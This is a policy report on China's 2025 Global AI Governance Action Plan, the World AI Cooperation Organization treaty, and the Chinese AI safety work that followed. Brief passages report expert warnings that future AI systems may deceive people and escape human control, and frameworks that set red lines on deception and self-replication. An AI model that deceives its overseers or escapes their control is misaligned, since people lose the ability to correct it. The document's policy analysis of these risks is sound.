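# China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization: what was proposed and what followed

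## What was announced in Shanghai in July 2025

On 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, China announced two proposals for how countries should govern artificial intelligence together. The Global AI Governance Action Plan (the Action Plan) is a non-binding text of 13 points. China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in his opening speech.

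Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). As of December 2026, the Action Plan still has no legal force, though both of the United Nations bodies it endorses have started work.

### The conference and the earlier texts

WAIC is both a trade fair and a policy summit. Shanghai has hosted it every year since 2018, and more than 800 companies, most of them Chinese, took part in 2025 (Reuters, 2025). According to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), it began as a showcase for domestic AI policy, co-hosted by central government bodies, and grew into a venue for China's AI diplomacy. No official of the premier's rank attended before 2024, according to the *Special Edition* on the 2025 conference by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based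 AI safety organization that publishes the newsletter "AI Safety in China". Xi Jinping, China's leader, first attended in person in 2026.

Much of the Action Plan's vocabulary comes from two older texts. One is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi put forward in October 2023. China's deputy foreign minister, Ma (2025), still described it as the "blueprint" two years later in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*. The eleven suggestions in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2023) include equal rights for all countries to develop AI, testing systems graded by risk, human control of AI and more say for developing countries. China also opposed "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase Chinese officials often apply to American sanctions and export controls. In the final suggestion,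 China supported discussions within the UN on setting up "an international institution to govern AI".

WAIC issued the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) in July 2024. Its five headings cover AI development, safety, the governance system, public participation and social well-being. Many of its sentences are phrased as promises ("we agree", "we resolve"), but it is hard to tell who made them. Thome refers to "signatories", but the published text lists none. The official account of that year's opening, *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), has only one line on the declaration, stating that the conference issued it. It is also hard to tell who made the commitments in the Action Plan, which followed a year later.

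The United States released its AI Action Plan on 23 July, three days before the Chinese plan, and the press treated the two as a pair. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) covered the American plan on the day of its release. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* gives the gap correctly as three days, but the headline of CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* is wrong. The American document is a national strategy for beating China to AI dominance, with pillars on innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, while the Chinese one is an appeal to other countries. Three days is very little time to draft the Chinese plan's 13 points, and most of them have forerunners in the texts of 2023 and 2024, so the plan probably did not begin as a reply to Washington.

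### What is in the Action Plan

The English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes AI in its preamble as "an international public good that benefits humanity". It then lists six principles: AI for good and in the service of humanity, respect for national sovereignty, alignment with development goals, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation.

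In the Action Plan, sovereignty means that each country chooses its own rules. Several points repeat this idea, referring to "national conditions" and "developmental differences". Other points favour common standards and a safety framework that countries widely recognize. The plan does not specify what happens when a country's own rules conflict with the common ones.

Development takes up the most room. Point 1 is a general appeal to governments, companies, researchers and citizens to spread AI quickly. Point 2 is about research: international platforms for joint work, policies friendly to innovation, fewer "technology barriers". Under point 3, countries would put AI to use in factories, hospitals, schools, farming and the relief of poverty, and would share what they learn. Point 9 gives the public sector the job of going first, by adopting reliable AI in health care, education and transport,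 with regular safety assessments and respect for patents and software copyright. ("AI Plus", which appears in point 2, is China's name for its own programme of working AI into every industry.)

Point 4 of the plan covers power, networks and data centres. Point 7 covers their environmental impact, with proposals for low-power chips and joint standards on energy and water efficiency.

Point 5 covers open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, use and change. Several of China's best-known AI companies release their models in a similar way. Under this point, countries would build open-source communities across borders, share technical documentation, and write safety guidelines and a compliance system for such communities, but only "non-sensitive" technology would flow freely. Point 6 suggests a global platform for sharing data, along with privacy protection and more diverse training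 material.

Point 8, on standards, is one of the few that name outside institutions, in this case the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It also shows a translation problem that recurs throughout the subject. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and can cover accidents, misuse, cybersecurity and control of information. The two English versions of point 8 each give only one of these meanings. In the official English text, countries need standards on "security, industry and ethics", while Concordia AI's summary has "safety, industry, and ethics".

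Point 10 covers safety, with proposals ranging from risk assessment to emergency response. Point 11 covers the UN, which the Action Plan treats as the main channel for governing AI. It supports two UN mechanisms. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue) is a forum for discussing policy. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026) records that the UN Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. China did not invent these mechanisms, which were already on the UN's agenda through the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that point 11 urges countries to carry out.

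Point 12 covers capacity building, which means the training, infrastructure, data and other help that let poorer countries develop and use AI. Chinese and UN documents call these countries, in Asia, Africa and Latin America, the Global South. This point is the closest the plan comes to a list of tasks. "Leading countries in AI" are to work on infrastructure with developing countries, set up joint laboratories, run training programmes, hold events that match buyers with suppliers, and help produce datasets. They are also to build platforms for the mutual recognition of safety assessments, under which one country accepts the results of another's tests. Point 13, the last, encourages companies, think tanks and researchers to keep talking across borders.

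The Action Plan omits the complaints of 2023. It never uses the word "oppose" and does not mention monopolies, coercive measures or military AI. The reference to "technology barriers" in point 2 is almost all that remains of the dispute over chips. The plan does not accuse governments that disagree with China about export controls of anything, which may well have been intentional.

### How a typical point works

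Point 4 calls for speeding up the building of clean power, next-generation networks, computing power and data centres around the world, and for improving how these fit together. It also calls for a "unified computing power standard system", presumably a common way of measuring and describing computing capacity, and for helping countries, above all in the Global South, to develop AI suited to their conditions and gain real access to it.

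The text does not specify which government or company would build data centres in countries that have few, who would pay, where the chips would come from or when any of this should happen. It also sets no target, such as an amount of computing power or a number of countries connected, so nobody could show in 2030 whether the world had met point 4. The wording makes these omissions harder to notice because the meaning of "we" changes. In the preamble, "we" are the unnamed people who put the plan forward and call on "all parties" to act, but by point 4 "we" means everybody.

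The phrase "we need to" occurs 26 times in the Action Plan, in 11 of the 13 points. The other two use the softer verbs "call for", "support" and "encourage". Point 12 identifies which countries should move first, but only encourages them to do so. No point has a budget or deadline of its own.

### Its legal status, and whose plan it is

The Action Plan creates no legal duties and carries no signatures, so no government can be held to it, even politically, with the possible exception of China's. A treaty, such as the 2026 WAICO agreement, binds the states that become parties to it. A country that signs a treaty is a signatory, but it often becomes a party only after it has also ratified the treaty at home. A domestic regulation binds people and companies inside one country. China has several for AI, including the 2023 measures on generative AI services, which are listed in the American National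 Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). A declaration, such as the one on AI governance adopted by the leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies, usually isn't legally binding, but it does show which governments agreed to what.

Sources differ on how far the plan is China's own. The Foreign Ministry posted the text on its website with a note that the conference had published it. Reuters and Yao et al., at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote that China had released it. *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), an opinion piece in the state-run China Daily, credited "China and global partners", but the plan names no partner. Concordia AI noted that the plan was issued in the conference's name and did not come directly from the central government, which is the distinction that matters most for what came later. It also found no public sign of which government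 bodies would carry out the plan, or how.

Four days after the conference opened, the Chinese government associated itself more closely with the Action Plan. In *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025), the Spanish version of a letter to the UN Secretary-General, China's ambassador Fu Cong presented the plan as a follow-up to the Global Digital Compact and asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The UN did so the next day. Member states can routinely request this, and circulation does not imply endorsement by the UN or any other country. Even in this letter, Fu described the plan as published at the conference.

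The Action Plan seems to be a Chinese diplomatic text rather than a government programme because, unlike two documents from July 2026, it does not identify an office that readers could ask about progress. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes the first, a plan for international AI cooperation in eight areas issued by the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, and other departments. The second is a plan on AI ethics, which a ministry undertook to work with international organizations to put into practice, according to China's State Council.

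### Li Qiang's speech and the proposed organization

According to the official summary of Li's speech in CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025), he asked for wider access to AI, more joint innovation and common governance, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, especially with the Global South. He also said that AI must remain a tool under human control. This is the closest the summary comes to what researchers call loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop.

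Li's full remarks never appeared in print, according to Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, but news agencies reported some of the sharper passages. According to Reuters, Li called global AI governance "fragmented", warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent among the obstacles. He did not name the United States. His speech that morning thus included a grievance that the drafters had kept out of the Action Plan.

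Li proposed creating a new body, but some coverage went further. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) reported that he had announced "the creation of a Chinese-led body". Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), citing unnamed "sources involved in the matter", reported more cautiously that China was "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the headquarters and was ready to discuss arrangements with countries willing to join. The early English reports used a lower-case description, "a global AI cooperation organization", while the Chinese reports already used WAICO's current name.

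China Daily's *每日一词* (2025), a column that explains official phrases in Chinese and English, set out three aims:

- **Innovation cooperation.** WAICO would be a platform that matches supply with demand, to promote practical AI projects between China and other countries and among those countries themselves.
- **Inclusive development.** It would help the Global South to build capacity, so that developing countries benefit equally from AI.
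- **Coordinated governance.** It would gradually form a global framework and standards that have broad agreement.

Matching supply with demand also appears in point 12 of the Action Plan. This makes the proposal partly commercial, which the word "governance" can obscure. A country might join to find a supplier of cheap AI services and have little interest in rules.

The three aims match, almost word for word, the headings of three suggestions Li made in his 2024 WAIC speech. Under the last of them, he had already asked for "an international mechanism with universal participation". Under Xi's 2023 initiative, discussions within the UN were to lead to an international institution for AI. In July 2025 China instead proposed to work out the arrangements with whichever countries wanted to join, and described the result as a useful complement to the UN's efforts.

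The announcements included no charter, membership rules, voting system or budget. Concordia AI judged that planning was at an early stage, citing the word "tentatively" and the lack of a timeline. According to InnovationAus' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*, Ma Zhaoxu described the proposed organization to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany, on the day of Li's speech. He invited them to help with the initial design.

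## The safety provisions and what became of them

### What "safety" can mean

A Chinese official who promises *anquan* (safety or security) in AI may mean preventing misuse, preventing loss of control, or keeping chatbots from producing text that the state forbids. Work on one does little for the others, so a model that avoids every banned political topic may still write effective malware.

Information control is the best-supported reading of what "safety" means in practice. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, collects four analysts' observations for the Asia Society. One of the four, Alvin Wang Graylin, says contacts close to China's regulators told him that the working definition of safety there is security and information control.

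The Action Plan's principles include "controllability" (可控). In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies noted that the term may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The word alone is therefore not evidence that the drafters were worried about humans losing control of AI.

Point 10 has the same translation problem as point 8. In a single sentence, the official translators used first "secure" and then "safety" for *anquan*. The Chinese original, which China submitted to a UN commission, is in UNCTAD's *Contribution by China* (2025).

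### What the plan asks for

Under Point 10, the plan's main safety clause, countries would assess AI risks promptly and sort systems into categories and tiers, so that the riskier ones get stricter treatment. They would build a system for testing models, share information and prepare for emergencies. They would also spend more on research and make AI more interpretable, so that people can find out why a model gave a particular answer. To counter misuse, the plan proposes traceability, which presumably means keeping records that link a harmful output to the service behind it.

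Most of the plan's safety provisions date from Xi's 2023 initiative, which included testing by level of risk, tiered management, explainability and traceability. The newer ideas are in points 5 and 12.

The safety guidelines for open-source communities in point 5 matter because developers can't take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) after publishing them, and users can strip out the safeguards. But the plan contains no test for when a model is too dangerous to publish. It also doesn't define "non-sensitive", its one limit on sharing.

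The mutual recognition of safety assessments in point 12 is probably the plan's most ambitious safety idea, since the 2024 declaration went only as far as sharing testing practices. Oddly, the plan lists it among the measures to help developing countries. Point 12 is more likely to lead countries without their own testing institutes to accept Chinese test results than to bring about mutual recognition between China and the United States, which make the strongest models. Accepting Chinese results would save those countries money and make Chinese models easier to sell there.

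The safety clauses in points 8 and 9 are thin. Point 8 calls only for faster work on standards. Point 9 calls for regular assessments of public-sector AI but does not specify who would carry them out, how often, or what would happen to a system that failed.

Concordia AI's 2025 summary made the plan sound firmer than it is, saying that it included "a global framework" for "threat information sharing". In the official English version, countries only "promote the sharing of information" and develop an emergency response to risks and threats. The Chinese text partly supports the summary, because it contains the phrase "threat information sharing" (威胁信息共享) and calls for building mechanisms, which the English omits. But neither version has a global framework for sharing threat information. The "framework" in point 10 is for safety governance in general, and the worldwide part comes in a later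 sentence, the last one, on cooperation. Concordia AI seems to have read the Chinese correctly but combined separate parts of it.

Concordia AI also works in the field it reports on. It hosts a safety forum at WAIC and co-wrote a risk framework with a state-backed laboratory, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed one of the expert statements it covered. Its more hopeful readings are therefore worth checking against the original texts, though it did call the plan's practical impact uncertain.

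### What the plan leaves out

The Action Plan sets no red lines (things an AI system must never do or developers must never build) and no capability thresholds (test results at which a developer must stop or add safeguards). It does not mention loss of control by name.

The plan is vaguer about some dangers than its predecessors. The 2023 initiative demanded that AI always remain under human control, and Li Qiang repeated the demand on the morning of the plan's release, but the plan omits it. The plan also omits the initiative's request that major countries act prudently with military AI. Both earlier texts named terrorists and organized criminals as possible misusers, while point 10 mentions only "misuse and abuse". The plan names no body to carry out its safety provisions.

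The drafters had expert warnings about AI risks to draw on. In the days before WAIC, scientists including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Shanghai and signed the "Shanghai Consensus", which warned that future systems may deceive people and escape their control, and called for red lines that outsiders could verify. At the conference, Zheng Nanning, an academician who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that a system directing its own training could exceed human control. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, spoke about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

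Shanghai AI Lab, which is state-backed, had already written a risk management framework with Concordia AI that showed what thresholds could look like. It set red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and several other dangers, and an accompanying report gave the results of testing 18 models against them. None of this appeared in the plan's 13 points. The reason may simply be that a text meant to attract as many governments as possible is unlikely to include numerical limits.

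### What followed

Chinese institutions have done a good deal on AI safety since July 2025, and much of it resembles something in the plan, but little else connects that work to the plan.

| Provision | Later step | Evidence of a link to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation (point 10) | Revised company safety commitments, July 2025 | None known; the first version dates from December 2024 |
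| Emergency response (point 10) | Guidelines from the standards committee TC260, September 2025 | None known |
| Safety framework and tiered management (point 10) | TC260 frameworks 2.0 (September 2025) and 3.0 (September 2026) | None known; the series began in 2024 |
| Information sharing (point 10) | Agreement to promote a China–ASEAN AI Safety Network | Weak: Fudan researchers list it among developments since the plan |
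| Open-source safety guidelines (point 5) | One company's delayed release of its model weights, 2026 | None known |
| Safety standards (point 8) | 16 proposed national standards under discussion, May 2026 | None known |
| Regular assessment of public-sector AI (point 9) | None known | – |
| Mutual recognition of tests (point 12) | Proposals only | – |

The company commitments came out at the same conference as the plan, so they can hardly be a result of it. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition of institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, released them on the opening day. Five of the commitments were unchanged from 2024, including those to have a safety team, test models and be open about how the models work. A sixth now also covered the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, and a new seventh committed companies to international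 exchanges on safety. Five more companies joined, bringing the total to 22.

Concordia AI found the published notes on how companies keep these promises fairly generic. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* was harsher, noting that DeepSeek, then China's best-known AI developer, was absent from the second round and that none of the Chinese companies that had signed an earlier international pledge in Seoul had fulfilled it.

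TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, answers to the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main internet and AI regulator. Its AI Safety Governance Framework is China's closest equivalent to the "safety governance framework" of point 10. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the framework isn't binding but may preview future standards and perhaps regulations. Jiang (2025) reported in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the 2025 edition moved from using a fixed list of risks to managing risks over a system's whole life.

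There is a simpler explanation for these updates than the Action Plan. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules and uses the annual revisions to keep its influence. If so, versions 2.0 and 3.0 would have appeared without the plan.

The emergency guidelines of 22 September 2025, covered in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, sort incidents by type and severity but do not explicitly address the most extreme risks from advanced models. They are also domestic, whereas the plan was about what countries should do together.

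The same is largely true of standards. TC260's working group on AI safety brought more than 350 people to Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss the 16 drafts, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The drafts are national standards, whereas point 8 concerned international ones. CAICT has led work on several standards at the International Telecommunication Union, but Yao et al.'s examples cover topics such as code generation and model platforms rather than safety.

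The closest thing to a safety decision on open source came from the Chinese company Z.ai, which withheld the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late October 2026 China also had new export controls on AI. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China* that these would not end open-weight releases. In July, when such controls were still a rumour, Arcesati could not tell whether the motive was concern about dangerous models or about Chinese know-how leaking abroad.

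Yao et al. make the boldest claim for the plan's influence, describing China's international AI work since 2025 as "centered on" it. They are not neutral judges, because their research centre was launched at the same opening ceremony as the plan (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025*, 2025). They also recommend that China promote mechanisms for sharing threat intelligence, which suggests that point 10 had not produced them by July 2026.

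Xi, however, left the Action Plan out when he listed China's contributions to AI governance since 2023 in his speech at the 2026 WAIC, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026). He named a UN resolution, a capacity-building plan, an "AI Plus" cooperation initiative and WAICO.

No country is known to accept another's AI safety tests as a result of point 12. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety group and directs Shanghai AI Lab, raised the idea of mutual recognition in March 2026. Graylin heard it again that July in a WAIC session on advanced AI, as part of a proposal for cooperation between countries that don't trust each other. These countries would keep their own laws but share test suites and a common vocabulary for incidents. The proposal was modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies.

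The China–ASEAN network may be the likeliest place for a first attempt at recognizing a test. Ministers from China and Southeast Asia agreed to promote the network's launch, which is still some way from such recognition. Its tasks include safety assessment, early warning of model risks and emergency coordination.

### Xi's reference to loss of control

Near the end of his 2026 speech, Xi called on countries to keep improving "measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Earlier he had asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "is always under human control". According to Arcesati, this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, although he had used the term in January about future technologies in general.

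The Foreign Ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept the line on human control but left out the one on loss of control. Official summaries omit a great deal, so this proves little, though one might have expected the summary to include a new priority.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw the speech as a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu wrote in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and that officials treated dangers from the underlying models as remote while China's models lagged behind. Now that those models are close to the best, Lu argued, China has more reason to share foreign worries, or at least to appear to. Lu did not say which it was doing, and noted that China still places only modest demands on developers of foundation models, the general-purpose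 systems on which companies build products.

Arcesati was more doubtful. She found no clear sign that China's leaders share the international safety community's worry about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intended. The best evidence that they do was Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks", since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. Against that, she pointed to an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theory journal, where human control seemed to include preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI. That concern is broader than the worry about a rogue system, and a government could act on it without funding any alignment research.

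Graylin, who attended the conference, gave a bleaker account of the regulators and labs that would have to act. He reported that regulators still put information control first and gave little attention to catastrophic misuse, and that the leading labs treated safety as a matter of compliance, with loss of control largely absent from their priorities. Several people argued that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving less computing power for testing. That may be true, but companies short of chips have an interest in making that argument.

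Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, called Xi's remarks "groundbreaking". His evidence was mostly about China's institutions. China has no single equivalent of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to keep looking for one, because a network of organizations shares the work. Shanghai AI Lab builds the testing tools, including OpenCompass, a platform that runs models through hundreds of benchmarks. In Beijing, a Tsinghua University institute and a group under the researcher Zeng Yi work on which risks to test for and how to fit them into policy.

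Triolo acknowledged that Shanghai AI Lab would be testing its competitors, since it develops its own advanced models. He added that there is little public evidence that the lab has legal authority to demand a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release, and that its findings do not automatically affect whether regulators approve a product.

Graylin was mainly describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was mainly describing the research institutes, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. In China, the people who study loss of control have little power over the labs, and the regulator that has that power has mostly used it to regulate content. It is worth watching whether the institutes' concerns reach the regulator.

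There are signs that they have begun to. Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* described a shift in focus among Chinese safety researchers from bias and deepfakes towards weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that, months before Xi's speech, a major state-affiliated think tank had accepted that loss of control was a risk but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In September 2026, however, the AI regulator itself warned of loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, according to Concordia AI. This seems to conflict with Graylin's account from two months earlier. The warning is not a binding rule, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects rules to follow that require more testing before release and set stricter limits on what companies may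 publish.

Measured risks from frontier models have meanwhile grown. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests leading Chinese and foreign models and gives each a risk index in four areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the 2025 results, reports that the highest index on record had risen over a year by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks and 50% for loss of control. The indices for GPT and Claude models stayed low, while those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had early spikes. In May 2026 Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its August update, published after a new version of the monitor was launched, reported that the indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

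## How the proposed organization came to be founded

China published the Action Plan without assigning anyone to carry it out, but it intended the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to become a working institution. 38 countries have signed WAICO's founding agreement, though Chinese officials were still talking about setting up the organization as late as November 2026.

An intergovernmental organization is a body that states create by treaty and that can act in its own name, separately from each of them. To work, it needs a treaty in force, member states, a mandate (the tasks its members have agreed to give it), organs that make and carry out decisions, and money. WAICO got its mandate and first members on a single day in July 2026, but bringing the treaty into force, setting up the organs and securing funding are taking longer.

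### From proposal to signature

When Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design the organization in July 2025, he said that the work would start with technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could take part, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. That would have made writing guidelines WAICO's first job. (The word "launched" in the headline was about a year early.)

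Xi presented the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), this was the first time a Chinese leader of his rank had formally presented it at a multilateral summit. Xi hoped that countries would use WAICO to cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards. He also wanted AI to be "beneficial, safe and fair", three adjectives that later appeared in the founding agreement. A vice foreign minister repeated the proposal at another international meeting, but more than three months after Li's speech, Concordia AI still found that "details remain sparse".

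The next public step came on 17 June 2026, when China's State Council Information Office held a press conference on a white paper about global governance. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, reported that China was "accelerating the establishment" of WAICO. Fudan University, discussing that July's WAIC, did not mention a signing and said only that preparations would "continue to move forward". The signing took place four weeks after the press conference. Twenty-nine governments rarely agree on a treaty that quickly, so the negotiators had probably finished most of the text by June, and officials may have preferred not to name a date until they knew who would attend.

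The signing ceremony took place in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers who are also their foreign ministers, and Kazakhstan sent a deputy prime minister who is also its minister for AI. A deputy chief of staff from the presidential office signed for Russia. Belete Molla, the minister of innovation and technology, signed for Ethiopia, according to Addamah's *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, but the UN did not sign.

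The next day, Xi announced the founding at the WAIC opening. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called it a response to "the call of the Global South", and that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Two days later, a Chinese-language Xinhua report described the signing more modestly, as important progress at one stage of the effort to set up WAICO, and then described what would happen in the next stage.

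Eight more countries signed within about two weeks. The Caribbean island of Dominica signed on 30 July. The next day, representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed at a meeting with Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The ambassadors of Georgia and Tanzania also signed that day. Most of the eight signed through their embassies in Beijing, and only Brunei and Togo sent ministers.

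### What the agreement sets up

Under the agreement, WAICO is an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. It is therefore not a UN agency, and UN member states have no say in it unless they join. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI development healthy and orderly.

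*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* summarizes the agreement and cites a copy on the website Digital Watch. It was published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. Membership in WAICO is open to any state. The organization has two main organs, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies, and it can grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organization.

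Safety is one of the agreement's aims, but the listed tasks don't clearly include safety work. SESEC lists the mitigation of risks and the promotion of "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI" among the aims. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a communications body of post-Soviet states, describes a similar aim, but the main functions it lists for WAICO are harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source. Harmonized standards could one day include the standards for safety tests that mutual recognition would need. Neither summary mentions testing, incident reporting or limits on dangerous models.

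WAICO's three work priorities, as SESEC gives them, are to:

- build AI capacity in developing countries, through training, joint research, technological cooperation and exchanges on policy;
- match supply with demand, so that countries can put AI to use in their industries, and encourage them to build open-source projects together;
- support the UN, by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

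These are close to the three aims of July 2025, but the third has changed in an important way. It was to form a global framework and standards for AI, gradually and by broad agreement, and is now to help the UN do its work. Ma had also wanted to begin with guidelines, and Xi had put governance rules near the centre of his APEC proposal. On 9 November 2026 the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, according to Xinhua. Harmonizing standards is still among the functions in RCC's list, but China now presents WAICO mainly as a development body. That probably made it easier for governments to sign, because they risk less by joining an organization that offers training than one that may tell them how to regulate.

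Much of how WAICO works will depend on the agreement's clauses on Council voting, funding, and the number of ratifications needed to bring it into force. Neither the Foreign Ministry's account of the signing nor the summaries by SESEC and RCC cover any of these.

China can be outvoted if each member has one vote and a majority decides. If the Council works by consensus, China can block a decision, but so can any other member, including small ones such as Lesotho. Either rule would matter less if China paid for most of the Secretariat, because the main funder tends to influence staffing and projects. Many of the other signatories are poor, so China seems likely to pay a large share.

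WAICO becomes a legal person when its founding treaty enters into force, which usually requires a minimum number of ratifications. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier institution that China initiated, needed ratifications from at least ten signatories holding at least half of the capital. It reached that threshold in December 2015, six months after the first countries signed.

### Signatories and parties

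Published counts of WAICO's members differ mainly because they come from different dates. Twenty-nine countries signed on 16 July and eight more on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to the 37 that SESEC reported. By 9 November the Foreign Ministry was counting 38 members but did not name the new one. Economic Daily, a state-run newspaper, gave the same figure on 15 November.

These figures are all counts of signatures. Chinese officials call every signatory a "founding member", including those that signed two weeks after the ceremony. But a signatory that has not ratified has only a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, and a state that ratifies becomes a party only once the treaty is in force.

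China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved it on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, which Xinhua published the same day. At the same session, lawmakers also voted on Antarctica, water and the removal of a minister. The headline of Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) mentioned the ratification after a law against cross-border corruption. *Economic Daily* stressed that ratification had taken less than four months and presented this as proof of China's sincerity.

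The agreement has 38 signatories, and China's is the only ratification that the ministry has announced. Unless the agreement can enter into force with a single ratification, which would be unusual for a treaty of this kind, neither China nor any other country was a party to WAICO when China ratified.

### Who has signed

The named signatories break down as follows, using SESEC's list and its division into regions.

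| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Africa | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Europe | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **All** | **29** | **8** | **37** |

SESEC counts Russia as Asian, so the three European signatories are Belarus, Serbia and Georgia, none of them in the European Union. The Asian group includes four of the five Central Asian states and seven of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. Singapore, the most advanced ASEAN member in AI, did not sign. The African signatories include South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Algeria but not Nigeria or Egypt. Brazil is the only large Latin American country that signed.

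China is the only leading AI power among the 37 signatories. The United States has not signed, nor has any other G7 member or any EU country. South Korea, Israel and India are also absent. The signatories include many democracies, such as Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Senegal, but no Western ones.

The recruiting failed with three of the five countries that press coverage named in Ma's audience in July 2025. Qatar, South Korea and Germany are not on SESEC's list, while Russia and South Africa are.

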